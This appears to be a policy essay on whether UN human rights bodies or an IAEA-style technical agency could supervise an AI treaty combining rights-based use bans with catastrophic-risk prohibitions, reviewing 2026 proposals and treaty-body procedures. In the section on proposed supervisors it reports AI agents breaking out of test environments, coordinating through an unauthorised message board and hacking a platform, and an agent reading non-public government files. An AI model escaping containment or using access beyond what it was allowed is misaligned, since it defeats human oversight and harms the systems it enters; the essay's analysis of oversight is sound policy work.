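# Whether Human Rights Bodies or Technical Agencies Could Supervise a Combined AI Regime

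## What would the supervisor of a combined AI regime have to do?

A combined AI regime would be an international agreement, or a linked set of agreements, that puts two kinds of prohibition on artificial intelligence in one legal framework. Rights-based use bans forbid governments and companies from using AI in ways that violate human rights, for example by scoring citizens on their conduct or tracking them in public with facial recognition. Catastrophic-risk prohibitions forbid anyone from building, training or releasing AI that could cause mass harm through its capabilities or by escaping human control. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists, but officials are asking for something like it. Arab News reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a global framework within a year with "independent and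 credible oversight".

Existing law covers part of what a combined regime would cover. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time remote biometric identification by police, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These bans all concern what people do to other people with AI, and none limits what a system may be capable of, as The Next Web pointed out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI, similarly focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. Two years later only the EU had deposited one, according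 to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Governments have achieved less on the dangers of the technology itself. Even on the single issue of autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for more than a decade, a UN conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a plan to work on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

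### The two kinds of prohibition

Campaigners call this sort of absolute prohibition a red line. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, includes both kinds in its list of examples of what states might agree on. Its organisers do not endorse any particular item.

Their examples of banned uses include social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, opposed in a 2021 recommendation. Another is systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. To address catastrophic risks, the list would ban developing AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that nobody could immediately switch off after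 losing control of them. Scientists from China and the West had already listed autonomous replication and improvement first in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

A use ban covers what a user does to other people with an AI system. The same face recognition software can unlock its owner's phone or pick a demonstrator out of a crowd, and only the second use might be banned. But a developer can break a catastrophic-risk prohibition inside a locked data centre, before any outsider has encountered the system.

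Use bans and capability caps also have different legal starting points. The advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2026) points out that states and companies must already respect privacy and equality, and that any restriction on such rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a study of how states' existing obligations apply throughout the life of an AI system, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre summarised in *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. A use ban would therefore make states' existing duties more specific, while a cap on the capability of AI models would mostly be new law, with no comparable body of past decisions behind it.

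Some prohibitions depend on both a system's capabilities and how people use it. The *Global Call* lists "large-scale superhuman persuasion" as a use, but its proposed ban applies only where a system demonstrably persuades better than human experts and somebody uses it to manipulate large populations. A supervisor would need to test the system's persuasive ability and make a human rights judgement about whether its use was manipulative.

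### The five functions of supervision

Supervision covers five functions. International institutions already perform, or are due to perform, each of these under some treaty, but a single treaty seldom covers all five.

- Interpreting the rules means deciding what the words of an agreement cover. Once the Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force, its Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of the member states, will interpret it.
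- Gathering facts means finding out what a state or company has done. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.
- Judging compliance means applying the rule to those facts. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does this when one member accuses another of breaking trade rules.
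- Responding to breaches means attaching consequences to them. Under the UN Charter the Security Council can impose sanctions, and one of its committees has kept blacklists of individuals.
- Hearing complaints means giving people outside government a way in. Under the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a person who has exhausted the remedies at home can take a complaint to the Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts.

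One institution need not hold all five. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions. It leaves open whether AI needs a hybrid with a dual mandate like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and also checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The supervisor of a combined AI regime would instead police two unlike sets of duties, so the IAEA's experience of promoting and policing the same technology offers little evidence about whether that can work.

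### What "credible" means

Credible oversight, in Guterres's phrase, requires two properties that an institution can have separately: legitimacy, and technical competence with access.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for the legitimacy of international institutions. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Ruling, for them, includes making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance. People who are subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to comply even with rules they dislike. For an AI supervisor, this matters most when it finds against a government, because the government will usually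 dislike the finding.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that the consent of states is enough. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on, and a rule that every state must consent would hand tyrannies a veto. Nor can an institution wait for global democracy, for which the social and political conditions are missing. Their own "Complex Standard" starts from the ongoing consent of democratic states, which they treat as a strong presumption and not as sufficient. They then add three substantive criteria:

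- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: it must deliver goods that people could not otherwise obtain. A feasible alternative that would deliver significantly more calls its legitimacy into question.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

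These criteria are matters of degree, and an institution that meets more of them has a stronger claim. The last part of the standard covers what the two writers call epistemic virtues, which require an institution to produce reliable information, justify its controversial decisions in public, and let outsiders contest the terms of its accountability.

A body is not legitimate just because it deals with human rights. Buchanan and Keohane's own example of a discredited institution is the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003 and which the Human Rights Council later replaced. They also warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. That warning applies to giving AI surveillance cases to a nuclear-style inspectorate because it has inspectors, or dangerous AI models to a human rights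 committee because it already meets.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's strong but rebuttable presumption of openness. A supervisor of frontier AI companies would hold model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and computer security details that it could not safely publish. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car, in which case the buyer may fairly assume the worst. An AI inspectorate could probably answer this concern by publishing its methods, reasons and error rates while keeping the companies' secrets, but it would have to make a deliberate effort to do so.

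*The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Karlsson Schaffer 2010) sets out to criticise the standard. Its emphasis on democratic states is awkward for AI because China hosts several leading developers, yet under the standard its consent confers no legitimacy. China's consent would still matter indirectly, since a ban on dangerous models that left out China would deliver far less of the benefit that justifies the institution.

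Technical competence with access means that an institution employs people who can establish the relevant facts and can reach the evidence they need. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. How much an auditor learns depends on the depth of access. In Scholefield, Martin and Barten's (2025) review of proposed treaties, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the shallowest access lets auditors only use a model as a customer would, while the deepest lets them examine its weights and internal activity and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. Tests have limits even with the deepest access, and Britain's AI Security Institute stated in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

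Competence requires more than engineering skill. A supervisor also needs to know how to interview frightened witnesses without exposing them to reprisals, and how to get into police archives, which can be as hard to enter as data centres. Competence and legitimacy also affect each other. A supervisor that cannot detect breaches fails on comparative benefit, and so loses some of its legitimacy.

### Two invented cases

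Two hypothetical cases illustrate the supervisor's work. In Case A, the police of a large city connect live face recognition cameras to a score they keep on every resident. A resident whose score falls below a set level cannot buy a long-distance ticket. The government cites a statute that authorises the system and says its purpose is to prevent crime. Residents who can no longer travel complain that nobody has told them why.

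In Case B, a company in another member state trains a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability then available. The training run exceeds the computing power threshold above which the agreement requires a declaration, but the company does not declare it. The finished model is stored on the company's servers and has harmed nobody.

| | Case A: the travel score | Case B: the undeclared training run |
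| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The statute; police orders and design documents that reveal the purpose; figures on how many people the cameras scan and how many the score stops; residents' testimony | Compute records from the data centre; tests of the model; interviews with staff |
| Judgement | Whether the system falls under the ban, and whether its effect on rights is lawful, necessary and proportionate | Whether the run crossed the threshold, whether the company hid it on purpose, and how dangerous the model is |
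| Likely complainant | A resident | An employee, or another government |

The supervisor of Case A may have to weigh costs and benefits even under an outright ban, as the EU's ban on social scoring suggests. That ban covers scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the original behaviour, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to that behaviour, so applying it can require a judgement about proportionality. Testimony matters to that judgement because documents can establish that the score blocks ticket sales, but only residents can describe the hospital appointment or the funeral they missed. Case A also raises a technical question, because if the police deny that the cameras feed the score, somebody has to read the software and the logs.

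Case B is partly arithmetic. Regulators can count the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. But the agreement would have to set a threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Any threshold would also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Under one proposal, states would review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want it revised every couple of months.

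Researchers also disagree about what computation to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add later work to improve the model and the computation used to run it. A company in Case B could say that its main run stayed below the threshold and that everything afterwards was refinement. The supervisor would then have to interpret the agreement before it could judge whether the company had complied.

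The supervisor would find it harder to judge whether a model is dangerous than whether the company should have declared it. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology doesn't show that it can help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests so convincing that a positive result would justify a halt. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have also drafted a treaty, would require developers to show that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries do, though they concede that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. The choice between these positions decides who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with present tests.

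IAEA teams that assess the safety culture of a nuclear facility review its documents and interview its staff about their attitudes to risk. In Case B, similar interviews could help establish whether the company miscounted or concealed the run.

People often assume that human rights bodies have the legitimacy to judge governments but no inspectors to find out what governments do, and that technical agencies have inspectors but lack comparable legitimacy. Both assumptions can be checked against the records of particular institutions.

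## Which supervisors have been proposed, and who rejects them?

Most proposals for an AI supervisor are modelled on a technical agency. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. A few weeks later Guterres said he favoured the idea, though only the UN's member states could create it.

He then appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, chaired by Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), proposed lighter institutions than an international agency, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in 2025. In a short section headed "An international AI agency?", the experts did not recommend creating one yet, but wrote that states might need an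 institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

Both parts of that condition look closer to being met than they did in 2024. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the new scientific panel has described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On concentration, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported Guterres saying in November that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lay with two countries and a limited number of companies.

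But neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect anything. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the UN has worked only on the demand side of AI, meaning its effects on the societies that receive it. The UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work on the supply side, where companies train and release models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He wants the UN to take on a role like the IAEA's, and expects companies to cooperate because they can cite a completed evaluation as a credential. That incentive would help with companies that want to look responsible, but not with one hiding a training run, as in Case B.

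### Designs from outside government

Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, has come closest to proposing one supervisor for both kinds of duty. He wants the UN to set up an International Data-Based Systems Agency. He avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because he doubts that the machines are intelligent. Like the IAEA, the agency would promote technical cooperation and peaceful uses. It would also supervise the whole field and decide which systems may go on the market, using human rights as the standard.

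Market approval would catch some violations and miss others. The agency could refuse to approve a product built to score citizens, but the police in Case A might assemble their travel score from ordinary cameras, face recognition software and a database, each of which could pass on its own. The model in Case B is not on the market. To deal with both cases, the agency would have to examine how systems are developed and used, which is a much larger job than licensing. It would also need staff who can judge whether an interference with rights is proportionate, and an agency modelled on the IAEA would not start with them.

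Treaty drafters have specified a supervisor's powers more precisely, but mostly only for catastrophic risk. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and move large stocks of AI chips into facilities that a technical body could inspect. The draft contains no rule on social scoring or mass surveillance. It would also restrict some AI research, which raises a rights question because somebody would have to decide whether a given restriction went too far.

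The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, and its examples include both kinds of prohibition. It left the design of the supervisor largely to governments. With less than a month to go, they have not agreed on any red lines.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a proposal on 21 September 2026 that more than thirty governments now support. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that warnings from people inside AI companies had prompted it, and he compared the institution he had in mind to the IAEA, according to A News. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the two-page text of the proposal, makes three requests.

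First, the signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. Second, they want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region. Third, they want UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution, based on mechanisms that already exist, which could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model passes a capability threshold.

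The wording of that sentence is weaker than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. An institution could enable verification just by publishing test methods and accrediting national laboratories, without sending its own inspectors. Convening states leaves the response to governments and does not commit them to anything. The text also does not forbid crossing a threshold. A developer who crossed one would trigger a meeting, so the call as it stands contains no catastrophic-risk prohibition for a supervisor to enforce. As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the proposal also creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It leaves governments to negotiate both.

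The call's only sentence on rights requires that AI be developed and used "in line with international law". International law includes the human rights treaties, so a government that wanted the institution to look at surveillance could cite that sentence. But the call never uses the words "human rights", and none of the three requests gives anyone the job of protecting them. The call also gives residents like those in Case A no way to complain.

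Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, though some press reports counted 22 countries. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

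The sponsors have not decided whether the institution should belong to the UN. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it was under the UN, the Romanian outlet DCNews reported. Støre looked to the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, which he considers more focused. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" to help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

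The choice between the UN and the G7 or G20 matters more for a combined regime than for model testing alone. The UN already houses the human rights treaty bodies and OHCHR, the office that staffs them. An AI agency in the same system could refer cases to them or borrow their experts under an ordinary agreement. The G7 and G20 have no human rights machinery, so a supervisor that grew out of either would have to create its own or leave human rights supervision out.

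Støre and Stubb brought leaders from 31 countries together online on 28 October. According to the Moldovan outlet Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*, they discussed how countries could trust the safety of frontier models, and steps towards common principles that every state could accept and companies could apply. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that experts from interested states are now to discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, called at the meeting for respect for fundamental rights as well as human control. The most concrete suggestion came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who proposed a pilot in which willing countries would securely share reports of AI failures and near misses, as international aviation does, according to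 The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. This is probably the easiest part of supervision to start with, because it would involve gathering facts without judging anyone.

### What the companies asked of the Security Council

Two days after the launch, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI more generally in 2023 and 2024. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that the Council has jurisdiction because AI threatens international security by making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

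Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed proposal. He asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems through which states could evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common testing standards, and a notification system for serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The ban would change little in law, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. But that treaty has no inspectorate, so the evaluation and verification systems would be the main addition.

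OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Like Miotti and Wasil's proposal, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Altman offered it as a principle for companies and did not ask for an international body to enforce it. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did. Such records would help a supervisor in Case B and sometimes in Case A.

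All of this concerned catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The speakers came closest to discussing rights when they raised concerns about concentrated power. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, named concentrated power as one of three major threats, and Delangue spoke of the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

The Security Council would be an awkward supervisor because the United States and China, which together host most of the leading developers, can each veto its sanctions. The Council's mandate is also limited to peace and security, which might cover a dangerous model but almost certainly not the travel score in Case A.

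### The Bridgetown call

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a framework within a year. According to allAfrica, his outline included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot manage this alone. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to complete the project.

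It is unclear how much a supervisor could do under this framework, because its organisers do not intend it to be law. Before the summit, Global Issues quoted Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Guterres told the summit that he wanted comparable assessments and common terminology without a one-size-fits-all model, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Under such an arrangement, a supervisor could test models and publish results, but it could hardly find a government or company in breach without binding rules.

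The organisers left military uses off the agenda, although Guterres repeated at the summit that he wants autonomous weapons banned. The closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The newspaper also reported that Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion to a fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, but the declaration named no donors for it.

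That fund may affect supervision. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such people cannot check what an international evaluator tells it, and cannot easily lend the evaluator staff. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries some computing power of their own.

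Companies have meanwhile made promises without any international supervisor. France promoted the Paris Call, a declaration it first published in November 2026 with five other countries and ten AI companies. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody yet knew how these commitments would be enforced. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

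### The American refusal and the Chinese alternative

The United States rejects any international supervisor for AI. Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that no global regulator would secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

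One of Kratsios's reasons is democratic. He said that the American people's representatives will make rules for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This is a serious objection to a distant regulator, and Buchanan and Keohane give similar weight to the consent of democratic states. But it assumes that each country's AI affects mainly its own citizens. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that, on the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. Australians have no vote on the rules OpenAI works under. Accascina gives another example, from earlier in 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone and two weeks later released it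 to roughly a hundred American institutions, in effect deciding who outside the United States could use it.

Kratsios also objected on grounds of competence, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted international bodies to help governments build expertise at home. Gill's figures suggest that most governments and the UN do lack that expertise. This is a reason to staff a supervisor properly, or to wait until someone can, but not a reason to reject a well-staffed one. The American government already tests frontier models with the laboratories, so it could supply much of the missing expertise.

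Trump's own argument was about competition with China. He said the United States was well ahead and would stay there, and that he would not stifle AI's growth. Even inspections that slowed nobody down would matter to a leader in that position, since inspectors might learn things a rival wants to know.

The refusal leaves room for the United States and China to cooperate without letting anyone else judge them. Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. By October, the Center on International Cooperation described a narrow deal between them on incidents.

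China wants the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, its envoy in Vienna, Li Song, said in April 2026 (China Daily, *China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance*, 2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal attention to development and security. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share the technology and coordinate rules, especially with developing countries, and not as an inspectorate.

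China gives up much less by supporting the UN as a venue than it would by admitting inspectors. It has signed neither the Finnish and Norwegian call, which has a verification clause, nor the Paris Call. Its proposals contain little about who would check a Chinese laboratory, and less about who would check the Chinese police. A supervisor that China helped to design might therefore be effective at providing access to technology but weak at enforcing either kind of prohibition.

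Reporter.gr reported that many analysts doubt a global standards body could achieve much without the American and Chinese governments, because the countries pressing hardest for safeguards are mostly buyers of AI. This seems right for catastrophic-risk prohibitions, since without their cooperation inspectors could not enter the data centres where companies train the most capable models.

Rights-based use bans depend less on the United States and China than a ban on dangerous training does. A state that submits its own police to outside scrutiny protects its residents whether or not those two countries do the same, and much of what a supervisor would need to see is in that state's own offices. A group like the thirty-two could therefore start supervising use bans among themselves now, while a ban on dangerous training would have to wait until the producers agreed to it or could be pressured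 into it.

Some leaders have suggested what that pressure might be. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants sales to depend on buyers being able to cut off a model in an emergency, and agreed that a company whose agent hacked a Barbadian bank should pay. Large markets such as the EU could probably enforce such conditions, but only on products that somebody wants to sell there. Barbados could not enforce them alone.

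### Objections from people who want AI governed

Other critics favour international rules but doubt the need for a new agency. The advisory body's 2024 decision reflected some of this caution, and the Finnish and Norwegian text also begins its third request with existing mechanisms. AI already falls partly within the mandates of the UN's specialised agencies, the human rights treaty bodies and national regulators, and a new institution would take years to negotiate and might duplicate their work. This position is strong for use bans, because the law and some of the institutions exist, but much weaker for frontier models. Accascina's observation that no multilateral body has staff who can examine a laboratory is still fair, and dividing the job among existing organisations would not by itself supply such staff.

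Another objection is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their largest models. They wanted regulators to focus on the companies building these systems and on present harms such as worker exploitation and synthetic media that reproduces oppression. Delangue made a related point in his speech to the Security Council, warning that fear and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about the technology.

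The proposals of autumn 2026 largely support the complaint. A supervisor built to the Finnish and Norwegian specification would spend its time on the capabilities of a few companies' models. Guterres's framework does slightly better, because he wants countries to test AI in their own conditions. A November brief from the UN's scientific panel pointed to the value of such tests, since models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A technical evaluator could measure that present harm, but its tests would not reveal that a police force was using an accurate system to track its critics.

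Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was calling for red lines on AI during the same weeks, but the call for control did not include his concerns. The omission may have helped the call spread. Its first signatories included the foreign ministers of Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye and the president of Kazakhstan, and an institution with authority over surveillance would have had to examine those countries' police and security services. All four states had backed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, but it is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

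## What can human rights bodies do?

Three of those four governments, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, already answer to a UN committee for how their police watch people. They have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which has more than 170 parties, but the United Arab Emirates has not. Article 17 protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, and Article 12 protects their freedom to move about their own country. A party that ran the travel score in Case A would have to defend it under both articles before the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 unpaid members the parties elect. Nine other human rights treaty bodies do comparable work on torture, racial discrimination, children's rights and other subjects.

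### How a committee reviews a state

A review starts with the state's report on how it is carrying out the covenant, which it submits within a year of joining and then whenever the committee asks, in practice every several years. Lawyers, campaigners and national human rights commissions also send reports, which are more likely to reveal breaches because few governments report their own. The committee sends the government written questions, then questions its delegation in public in Geneva, usually for six hours over two days. It drafts its conclusions in private and publishes them as "concluding observations", which set out its concerns and what the state should change. It marks a few recommendations as urgent, asks for an early reply on those, and grades the reply from A to E.

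Several committees now send states their questions first and treat the answers as the report. They hoped this would bring in more reports, but figures UN staff presented at the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026) show that the number arriving has fallen steeply since 2019. The Committee against Torture, which pioneered the method, still finds that it makes the questioning more focused, but a member of the racial discrimination committee told the same meeting to scrap it.

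The covenant and its duty to report bind the state, but the committee's concluding observations do not. The committee can't fine anyone or order the police to hand over a document, and only a few human rights bodies, such as the subcommittee on torture, which visits prisons, can inspect sites themselves. In Case A the committee would probably have the statute, photographs of the cameras and residents' testimony. If the government denied that the cameras fed the score, the committee could disbelieve the denial but could not check it. A state can also send no report. The rules let a committee review the state anyway, but this happened only once across 2024 and 2025.

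### How a complaint proceeds

The committee can take individual complaints only against states that have joined the First Optional Protocol, as Kazakhstan and Türkiye have and Bahrain has not. A complaint then goes through these steps:

1. A person who claims to be a victim writes to the committee and identifies the violation. Anonymous complaints fail, though the committee can keep a name out of the published decision.
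2. The committee checks that the person has tried the courts at home, unless those remedies take unreasonably long, and that no other international body is examining the same matter. In urgent cases it can ask the state to hold off from doing irreparable harm in the meantime.
3. The state has six months to reply in writing, and the complainant can answer.
4. The committee decides in closed meetings, on the written evidence, and publishes its "Views".
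5. If it finds a violation, it names a remedy and asks the state to report within 180 days on what it has done.

Lawyers disagree about how much a state must do when a human rights committee upholds a complaint against it. The Human Rights Committee maintains in General Comment 33 (2008) that its findings, called Views, have some important characteristics of a judicial decision and that states must cooperate in good faith. Many governments treat the Views as advice. In 2018, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the state to compensate a woman whose complaint the committee on discrimination against women had upheld. Few other national courts have gone that far.

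A resident who cannot buy a ticket in Case A is plainly a possible victim, but Case B has no victim because the undeclared model has harmed no one. The committee faced a similar problem when 6,588 Dutch citizens complained about their government's plan to host nuclear cruise missiles. In 1993 it held the complaint inadmissible because the deployment did not put the complainants under an imminent threat to their right to life. A complaint from someone who feared a dangerous AI model in a locked data centre would probably be inadmissible too.

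A periodic review doesn't require a victim, however, and the committee reads the right to life broadly. General Comment 36 (2018) treats the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction as incompatible with that right and requires states to stop such weapons from spreading. The committee could extend this reasoning to AI that helps people build them, which would give a catastrophic-risk prohibition some basis in existing law, but it would still need another body to test the model.

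### The Council, its experts and OHCHR

The Human Rights Council consists of governments, not experts. The General Assembly elects its 47 members for three-year terms, and they decide by majority with no veto. Their resolutions do not bind states, but they can set up investigations that a powerful member opposes. In October 2026 the Council extended its fact-finding mission on Sudan by 28 votes to 10, with nine abstentions, although China voted against it, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

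The Council also runs a peer review, the Universal Periodic Review, which covers every UN member about every five years, regardless of which treaties it has ratified. The state writes a report, OHCHR compiles what UN bodies and outside groups have found, and other governments then make recommendations, which the state may accept or simply note. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam actively contributes to UN Human Rights Council's 63rd session* (2026) reported that the Council finished reviewing 15 countries at its September and October session. Governments review one another gently when they want the same in return, but the procedure's great merit has been that every state took part.

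Not all states still take part in the Human Rights Council's reviews of their records. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025, having withdrawn from the Council's work earlier that year, and Nicaragua has also refused to cooperate. *HRC63* (2026), a summary of civil society's views published by the International Service for Human Rights in Geneva, calls for states to hold a special debate on both refusals before the current round of reviews ends in 2027. China took part in its last review, in January 2024.

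The Council's special rapporteurs and working groups are faster than either kind of review. These unpaid experts each cover a theme or a country. They can write to any government or company about an alleged abuse without waiting for a court case or checking which treaties a state has joined. The expert on privacy could therefore raise Case A within weeks. They publish the letters and any replies. They need a government's invitation to visit its country.

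Besides staffing all of this, OHCHR monitors human rights through its field offices and publishes its own findings. It doesn't need a Council vote to do either.

### What the funding crisis has done

These procedures depend on committees meeting and staff preparing the files. Since 2024 the UN has not had enough money for either. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026) documents the effects up to March 2026, and the deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo, gave later budget figures in August at the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*.

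| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OHCHR's approved regular budget | $246.47 million | $221.19 million |
| Share of it OHCHR received | 78% by December | About 80% by late August |
| Treaty body meetings cancelled | 40% | 43% |
| Reviews of states | 39 postponed | About 86 expected |
| Country visits per special rapporteur | One, instead of two | About one |

According to ISHR's *UN80*, the chairs of the treaty bodies told the General Assembly in autumn 2025 that they had lost 30% of their meeting time to cancellations. The 40% in the table is probably higher because it measures the loss against the time that the UN's funding formula allows, which the committees were not getting in full even before the crisis.

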